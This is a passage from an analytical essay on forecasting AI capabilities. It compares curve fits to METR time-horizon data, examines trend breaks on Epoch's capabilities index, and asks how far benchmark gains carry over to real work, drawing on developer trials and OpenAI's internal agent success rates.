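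A poor setup can understate a model's ability. Dan and colleagues ran Inkling, an open-weight model, with three different scaffolds and got scores from 84.1% to 91.6%. Scores for two other open-weight models varied by less than two points. If testers get better at running models over the years, some of the rise in scores will come from better testing rather than better models.

### Telling a real gain from an inflated one

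Keeping test items private makes them less likely to end up in training data. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a lower time horizon on METR's private tasks. Such a gap can be a warning that public results may be inflated, but it can also come from a different mix of tasks, as METR's analysis suggested in this case. Developers can also still train on tasks similar to the private ones. And secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the items for defects, whereas OpenAI and Dan and colleagues were able to audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

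Questions written or altered after a model's training can be used to test whether it relies on remembered questions. Anthropic made new versions of questions in CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts. Mythos Preview scored 85.1% on the new versions and 83.2% on the originals, which suggests that memorization had little effect, though the new versions could have been slightly easier. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because many of the images were in the training data and equally difficult variants were hard to make.

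The choice of fresh items can itself make progress look larger than it is. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that designers sometimes pick questions because the current leading models fail them. Those models then start with unusually low scores, so other models seem to have made more progress than they have. Fresh items also can't expose targeted training if they closely resemble the old ones.

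Rerunning older models under the current setup shows how much of a rise in scores came from better software, larger budgets or fixes to the tasks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets. This check can't detect contamination, because a rerun doesn't change the data each model was trained on. The current scaffold may also suit newer models better than older ones.

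Testers could learn more by combining the checks, running an old and a new model on both the public items and a fresh private set with the same software and budgets. If both models score ten points lower on the fresh set, the public scores may be too high or the fresh items may be harder, but the gain from the old model to the new one is the same on both sets. If the old model loses two points and the new one loses ten, eight points of the gain on the public items didn't carry over to the fresh set. Targeted training could still go undetected, because it would raise the new model's score on both sets.

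## How much does a forecast depend on the chosen curve and on a steady pace?

The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but it can move a forecast for the 2030s by several years. Curves that fit the same past results equally well may diverge quickly after that. A change of pace causes a similar problem, because the forecaster has to decide which years are still useful for estimating the current rate.

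### Four curves through the same results

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Moss fitted four curves to METR's January 2026 results. Moss placed the models on a scale of ability where a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. The four curves were a straight line, a quadratic (which bends upward), a power law (which can bend either way), and a saturating curve (which levels off at a ceiling). The fits were Bayesian, so each combined the data with prior assumptions and gave a range of probable dates.

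All four described the past about equally well. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to favor any of them. The dates at which the curves reach two distant time horizons are much further apart:

| Assumed curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
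| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year one. The second gap is longer than the exponential curve's 28-month 95% interval. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so a forecaster who publishes only one of them leaves out a large part of the uncertainty. Moss also treated METR's human completion times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow.

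Moss seems to use a clock month of about 730 hours. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes doubles every 4.3 months, as Moss estimates for the exponential curve, it reaches 167 hours in September 2027, before the interval for that curve begins. The definition of a month shifts all the dates but doesn't explain why the curves disagree.

A METR researcher replied that the organization's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. When Moss added the older results, the curves' scores were still close, but the series now had a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

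Results since then haven't settled the matter either. Steady doubling at about Moss's rate would have given a horizon of 23 hours in September 2026. Faisal reported an estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.8 of a doubling higher. This slightly favors the accelerating curves, but the uncertainty in a single horizon is larger than that difference, and METR had changed its tasks in between. Even the saturating curve is hard to exclude, since 40 hours is well short of a month.

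### A curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the exponential trend more directly. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function. The parameter γ is the ceiling the horizon approaches, δ₁ sets how fast it rises, and δ₂ moves the curve earlier or later. A sigmoid rises fastest at its inflection point and slows after it. Kwa and colleagues tried a sigmoid in 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. With newer data, Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

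Their method gives the newest models nearly all the influence because it minimizes squared errors in raw time, while METR's trend line minimizes squared errors in logarithms. If the curve predicts half a model's true horizon, the squared error is 7 for GPT-4, which has a horizon of about five minutes, and about 6,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors would be equal. The date of the inflection therefore depends mostly on a handful of models released in 2025.

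The paper reports an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the sigmoid, because they fitted it by minimizing this same measure and it has three adjustable numbers instead of two. They also acknowledge that they calculated both errors on the same models they used to fit the curves, so the errors don't measure how well either curve predicts a new model.

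The sigmoid predicts a ceiling that can be checked against later models. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, in early June 2025. METR's time horizons, as compiled by Epoch AI, were 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve should be at about 100 minutes at the inflection. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. METR published the estimate on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the model isn't among the paper's 15. The interval around the estimate ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this result alone could not rule the ceiling out.

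Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours and a lower bound of 5.3 hours. METR measured it on the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.2 hours, just under Opus 4.6's lower bound. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is nearly eight times the adjusted ceiling, so the sigmoid failed as a forecast within a year.

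The failure doesn't mean that there is no ceiling, because data from the early part of a sigmoid can't reveal where it levels off. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as an exponential:

h ≈ γ × exp(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Doubling γ and lowering δ₂ by log 2 leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so ceilings of 1,000 and 2,000 hours would fit equally well until the horizon came fairly close to them. METR avoids a logistic trend for a similar reason, noting that small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings.

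The sigmoid falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half. METR's error bars have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so a slowdown would only be as large as that error once the horizon was halfway to its ceiling. The absence of a visible slowdown is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above current models, but very weak evidence against one ten times higher.

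Ge and colleagues also tried to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. They modeled the horizon as the product of two things, the ability of the underlying language model and the boost from training it to reason:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both terms followed sigmoids, the estimated inflection point for base ability was November 21, 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared, and for reasoning it was June 6, 2026. This version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Its forecast for September was also much too low. The seven-month trend gives a little over six hours for that month, and METR measured about 40.

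The researchers didn't offer either curve as a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, but they called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted later data used to choose between the models. They were right about the fragility, since a defensible choice of curve and error measure produced a plateau from the same results. Their own curve was just as fragile, and one more model would have changed it considerably.

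### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect the opposite error, with progress turning out faster than a straight line on a logarithmic chart implies. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa describes what he considers a good argument for this. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall to 50% at any task length. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

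We can't tell from the argument when the faster growth will begin or how sharp it will be. The argument also depends partly on using task length as the unit, because steady gains in ability would make the horizon rise steeply if very long tasks were only slightly harder than long ones.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a timelines model that forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. Kwa warns that the model is highly sensitive to one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how difficult each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

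A simplified calculation shows why one number can matter so much. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the previous one. The time needed for n doublings is then

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and T is n × D. Going from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours to 125 years of full-time work, about 250,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the results are:

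| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 125 years of work | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (r = 0.9) | 26 months | Late 2028 |
| The same (r = 1) | 45 months | Mid-2030 |
| 10% longer (r = 1.1) | 84 months | Late 2033 |

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and r stays below 1 forever, infinitely many doublings take a total time of D / (1 − r), where D is the length of the first. A value of 0.9 for r would therefore produce an infinite horizon within three years. The first few doublings could not easily distinguish this from a steady pace. Three doublings take 10.8 months at a steady pace and 9.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, a difference much too small to detect given the error in a single horizon.

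The evidence for acceleration is mixed. METR reports that an exponential fitted its 2019 to March 2025 data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Moss found that the more recent data favored an upward-bending power law over a downward-bending one. But when Moss fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date, so the date in such a forecast comes mainly from the forecaster's assumption.

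### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A curve that accelerates smoothly is hard to distinguish from a straight line that becomes steeper at one point. Such a lasting change of rate is called a trend break. The distinction matters for forecasting because smooth acceleration implies further speed-ups, while a single trend break doesn't.

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models up to December 2025 that had set a record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The lines fit best with the bend at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

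Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used measures that penalize the extra flexibility. These measures still favored the break, by a factor of about 6 on one and 13.5 on another. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, two lines did better 80% to 90% of the time. The size and date of the change were much less certain. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. METR's horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

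The whole interval for the date of the speed-up ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This is a little odd, because those models are the usual explanation for the speed-up. The method may explain the early date, since it required the two lines to meet and so could represent a sudden jump in September only as a bend some months earlier. Something else may also have changed before the models were released.

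Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. For each measure, it fitted every curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked that the results didn't depend on companies releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

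Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across the four. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test gives good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it will speed up again. The analysts also knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw two lines.

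WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained models for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

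Epoch AI later updated the ECI trend with data from September 1, 2026. Since September 2024, the record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. The updated trend gave a central forecast of 168 points for November 12, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out three days before that date and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ranks it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. Its score is about six points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend, and at the upper edge of the interval. If the trend had continued unchanged, a score that high would have had about a 1 in 20 chance.

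That is some evidence of another speed-up, but it is weaker than it first appears. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results arrive, so old scores change. Between its two analyses, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 while GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which reversed their order. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's comparison and 169 in the November brief. A shift of three points would account for half of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the line.

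The months before the record also show the risk of reading too much into a few models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and by mid-August the best score was only 162.5. On trend, it would have risen by more than four points in that time. A forecaster who looked only at those four months would have seen progress almost stop, but the best score then rose by more than 11 points in the next three months.

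### How many years should the line cover?

A long fitting window averages out noise, but it also averages together the rates before and after a change of pace. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for three years and then by 14 points a year for two. A straight line fitted to all five years has a slope of only 8.8 points a year and ends nearly six points below the latest results. If the index keeps rising at 14 points a year, the line's forecast for the next year will be 11 points too low.

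Starting the window at the break would solve this if the forecaster knew where the break was and had enough data after it. The usual formula for the standard error of a fitted slope shows what a short window costs:

standard error = s / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

In this formula, s is the typical distance of the results from the line, the dᵢ are the release dates and d̄ is their average. A shorter window increases the slope's error because it contains fewer models and their release dates are closer together. If companies release models at a steady rate, halving the window makes the error about 2.8 times as large.

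METR's estimates show both effects. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval for the doubling time on the original tasks of 162 to 223 days for models since 2019, and a wider one of 129 to 211 days for models since 2023. The two intervals overlap a great deal, so these figures alone don't establish that progress sped up. The interval widens less than the formula suggests because most of the models are recent.

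The error bars on a short window also leave out the bias from how the window is chosen. Forecasters usually pick the starting date after looking at the chart, and people tend to notice fast stretches. A window that begins just before an unusually good model, or ends with one, will exaggerate the rate. METR's shortest window happened to give the best forecast for September 2026, but relying on a short window would have produced a bad forecast from the ECI's flat spring and summer.

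The choice of window matters more for distant targets. A month of work, or 167 hours, is only about two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. AI would get there in spring 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in late 2027 at the original seven months. Even the later date is about two years before the 2030 date that Kwa endorsed for month-long tasks in his January note, where he still endorsed the long-run doubling time of six to seven months. For 125 years of work, the same two rates give mid-2030 and early 2034.

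The faster growth since 2024 has already brought forward the projected date for month-long tasks, whether or not it continues. The choice of which years to fit matters more than any of the corrections ErnestScribbler tested, since moving the starting date from 2019 to 2023 shortens the doubling time by a third on the revised tasks.

### Resource limits and new methods

A line fitted to past scores doesn't account for what causes progress, and the most common reason to expect the trend to slow is that those causes can't keep growing. Companies can't keep multiplying the computing power used for training as they have since 2019, because they would eventually need more money, chips and electricity than the world economy can supply. A reader commenting on Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* objected that extending an exponential without knowing what drives it, or when that will run out, is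 guesswork. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected instead that human working time is too arbitrary a measure of difficulty to predict anything.

Reinforcement learning may reach a limit sooner. When it used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase that share tenfold without greatly increasing its total budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total budget. If reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up since 2024, progress should slow then. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

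A limit on resources wouldn't necessarily create a ceiling. Suppose the time horizon grows as a fixed power of computing power. If computing power then takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon, but the horizon keeps growing. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line would become less steep but stay straight. A sigmoid, such as the one Ge and colleagues fitted, describes a much more drastic slowdown, in which the horizon levels off.

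In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and concluded that each could likely be overcome. Companies could therefore probably sustain these trends until then, but they will only do so if investors keep paying for exponentially larger projects. The analysis also stops at 2030, while many forecasts based on these trends give later dates.

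The other reply to the resource argument is that new methods have so far taken over when old ones slowed. Ge and colleagues think that in 2024, gains from larger models and more data were leveling off because of the cost, and that reasoning then kept overall growth going. Someone who had forecast a plateau from model size and data alone would have been wrong.

They also used a simplified model to work out what happens if no new methods arrive. In it, overall ability is the product of k technologies, each following its own sigmoid, with the inflections evenly spaced in time. At first every technology grows like eˣ, where x is time, so the product grows like e to the power kx. When one technology levels off, the exponential growth rate falls from k to k − 1. Growth slows again as each remaining technology levels off, and stops after the last. Keeping the rate constant requires new technologies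 to arrive as fast as old ones level off.

METR's trend line doesn't show how many such technologies remain. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but point out that this doesn't guarantee another. The shift to reasoning is one clear example of a handover, which isn't enough to establish how often they happen. A forecaster has to judge this from knowledge of the research, as the paper recommends.

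The resource argument rarely includes a date for the slowdown. It would have sounded just as convincing in 2022 or 2024 as it does now, and forecasts that assumed a slowdown then would have been too low. It matters little for forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks, because a limit would have to take effect within months to delay that by much. A 125-year horizon requires more than 12 further doublings, so there is a much stronger case for expecting the pace to change along the way, though it could either speed up or slow down.

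## Does progress on benchmarks carry over to real work?

Progress on benchmarks partly carries over to real work. AI has become clearly more useful at work since early 2025, but the tasks it completes there are much shorter than its benchmark results suggest. It is unclear whether the two are improving at the same rate, which matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. If AI handles tasks a thirtieth as long at work as on a benchmark, and that fraction stays constant, the benchmark trend still predicts progress at work, with a delay. If that fraction shrinks, extending the benchmark trend will overestimate progress at work.

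### How test tasks differ from work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by computer, so people and AI agents can attempt them on equal terms. Real work is usually less clearly defined. An employee may need to know what a colleague said last week or why the team dropped an earlier design, and often no automatic test can show whether the result is good enough. When Kwa and colleagues published their original study, they noted that AI models could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

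They also tried to measure the difference by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task comes from a real-world setting, requires real-time coordination or uses up a limited resource. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For each extra point of messiness, the models' success rate fell about eight percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. But success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which suggests that the gap between them stayed constant. This is only weak evidence about jobs like writing a research paper, because even the messiest tasks in the study were less messy than that.

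The kind of work matters even more. In a July 2025 follow-up, METR estimated time horizons from benchmarks in several other fields. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model clicks through websites and programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years of progress at seven months per doubling. Horizons grew at similar rates in most fields, but much more slowly in self-driving. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

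A gap of this kind can close quickly. Soon after the original METR study, an Epoch AI essay noted that the best models scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, while people scored about 73% and typically took 112 seconds per task. Yet the same generation of models could do hour-long software tasks about half the time. By the end of 2025, the best OSWorld score was 72.6%, nearly equal to the human score.

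The essay gave two more reasons why models with hour-long horizons had not automated most hour-long work. First, they are not reliable enough. Extrapolating the success curve of a model with a one-hour horizon suggests that it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute, although METR has too few very short tasks to check this. Second, they lack context. AI can write a good email, but it may not know whether its user wants the job on offer or what the two correspondents discussed last week.

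### Witkin's critique of the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results reveal almost nothing about real work and that forecasters should stop using them. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, from people it recruited mostly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for speed and success, but Witkin argues that most people could still earn more by working slowly. METR's staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions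 or working out how to submit an answer.

On a small set of real problems from METR's code, the METR engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A five-hour horizon might therefore mean that AI can do what someone who knows the project does in an hour or less. METR accepts that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need.

The best reply is that the doubling time stays the same if all the human times are off by the same factor. Witkin answers that the error probably varies by task, because an expert may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones.

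That would slow growth but wouldn't eliminate the trend. The original tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings of length. If experts were 18 times faster on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, that range would shrink by 4.2 doublings, and the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to a little over nine. If experts were five times faster on the longest tasks, the doubling time would be about eight months. The faster recent trend is more sensitive to this correction because it depends mostly on the longest tasks.

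Witkin also objects that METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times, and doubts that anyone could calculate it properly. ErnestScribbler later tried, and the doubling time barely changed.

A commenter on Witkin's article suggested that critics state exactly how far they expect the trend to generalize, so that others can test the prediction. The commenter recalled that some critics, including Gary Marcus, had expected the exponential trend not to appear outside software. METR's follow-up on other fields found that it mostly did appear there. Witkin's critique is therefore a good reason not to read horizons as hours of professional work, but a weaker reason to ignore the trend.

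### What happens when people use AI at work

METR tested AI's effect on real work in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

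Most developers in the trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Taken at face value, that figure suggested AI would save time, but these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had high standards for documentation and style. The trial also measured how much AI helped a person, while the time horizon measures what AI can finish alone.

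METR repeated the experiment with newer models and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither result was statistically significant. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a good measure.

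METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. AI therefore became more useful at work as its benchmark scores rose, but two trials, the second biased, can't show how fast its usefulness grew.

In another study, published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. These four would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human-written fixes. Unlike human contributors, the AI models, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR didn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

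If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes every year, the benchmark would always overstate useful work by a factor of two. METR found some signs that the gap was widening. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though METR considered this evidence weaker than its main result.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America quoted the newer grade but also reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and Faisal wrote that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. In another task, models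 graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's grades show improvement on at least one task that a computer can't score, but they are too coarse to calculate a doubling time from. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### When benchmarks understate what AI can do

Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. After about two weeks and $20,000 in computing costs, they had written around 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system's core. A person would probably need many months to write such a compiler, yet METR put the same model's horizon at about 12 hours.

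Writing a compiler suits AI especially well. The language has a precise definition, thorough tests already exist, and Carlini's agents could compare their results with those of an established compiler. Carlini also put considerable effort into the tests and the software that coordinated the agents. Cursor's web browser, which hundreds of agents wrote in about a week in January 2026, is weaker evidence. It had more than a million lines of code, but outside developers had trouble building it and found that it relied on existing open-source components.

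These projects go well beyond a 12-hour task, and they show that someone who relied on the horizon alone would have underestimated AI on large software projects with good automatic tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came to a similar conclusion about software tasks that are easy to verify. But the projects don't show that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of several months, because the agents could divide much of the work among themselves, and METR doesn't count a collection of separable jobs as one long task.

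The time horizon METR's approach produces depends heavily on the choice of task. Epoch AI cited a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applied the approach to chess and gave the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those horizons did not measure the programs' ability to do other work.

### How long are the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers actually give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding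 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the share completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's chart suggests. METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If its success curve is typical, it should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks.

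Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. AI is automating some parts of the process, but people remain involved.

Part of the difference between METR's chart and OpenAI's data comes from what OpenAI counts as success. Its success rate excludes tasks that an agent finished with human intervention, even if the agent only asked a researcher one question. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an analysis of the September report, noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had required at least one intervention. Counting those tasks would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length in that period.

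The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers assign. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers assigned equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. If 70% were coding tasks, it would be 41%, with no change in the agents' ability.

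OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. People elsewhere have begun to delegate longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement.

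### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the companies' data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimated a model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate was 33 times the length of task that OpenAI's own agents complete 80% of the time, and 41 times the equivalent length for Google's agents.

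Naam also compared both companies with the most capable model available on September 1, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and estimated benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours for the models used in the smaller ratios.

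Critics have raised three objections. The first is that the ECI is a poor basis for estimating time horizons. Ho and colleagues tested their conversion only on horizons of a few hours, so figures like 26.7 hours are extrapolations. But METR found a similar result by measuring horizons directly. Its 80% horizons have ranged from about a quarter of the 50% horizon, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to about a tenth, for Claude Opus 4.6. If the same holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is between four and ten hours, which is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That range supports Naam's ratio of 33, but 133 looks much too high.

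Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate the best AI. This is a fair criticism of the larger ratios, which compare one company's agents with the best model from any company, but it doesn't affect the smaller ratios, which use the same company's model on both sides. For Anthropic's lead to explain a 33-fold gap, it would have to be about five doublings on real work, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, even though the two companies' public models have had similar ECI scores.

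We can't settle from Anthropic's own data whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real work, because most of the evidence isn't public. METR (2026) had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The last objection is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. A researcher might ask for an analysis of a file that no longer exists, or for an experiment that cannot work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set. If 20% of the tasks at work were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80%.

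A rough calculation from OpenAI's October figures suggests that impossible tasks explain some, but not most, of the gap. The calculation uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Fitting the usual success curve through these points gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. The horizon rises to 26 minutes if 10% of the tasks are impossible and to 44 minutes if 20% are. A 44-minute horizon would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 12.

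Differences in how OpenAI and METR estimate human time may matter more. The same fitted curve gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, and METR's 40 hours is about 18 times as long. METR's own engineers were between five and 18 times faster than its contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, 2.2 hours of that person's work could take a contractor 11 to 40 hours. This difference in whose hours are counted could then explain much of the gap, and possibly all of it at the 50% level. The explanation is plausible but not established, because METR's comparison covered only a few tasks.

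Naam's warning still holds for someone who wants to know what AI can do at work today. An employer cares about the hours of its own experienced staff, and AI replaces far fewer of those hours than a reader might expect from METR's chart.

### Is the gap constant or widening?

A constant gap delays a forecast by an amount that is easy to calculate. If benchmark horizons are R times as long as horizons at work, and both double every D months, then

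delay = D × log₂ R

With R at 33 and a doubling time D of 3.6 months, AI can handle tasks of any given length at work 18 months after it can handle them on the benchmark. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay is almost three years.

If R grows, the delay gets longer every year. The number of doublings per year at work is then the number on the benchmark minus the number in R. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year. If R doubles once a year, horizons at work double only 2.3 times a year, or about every five months.

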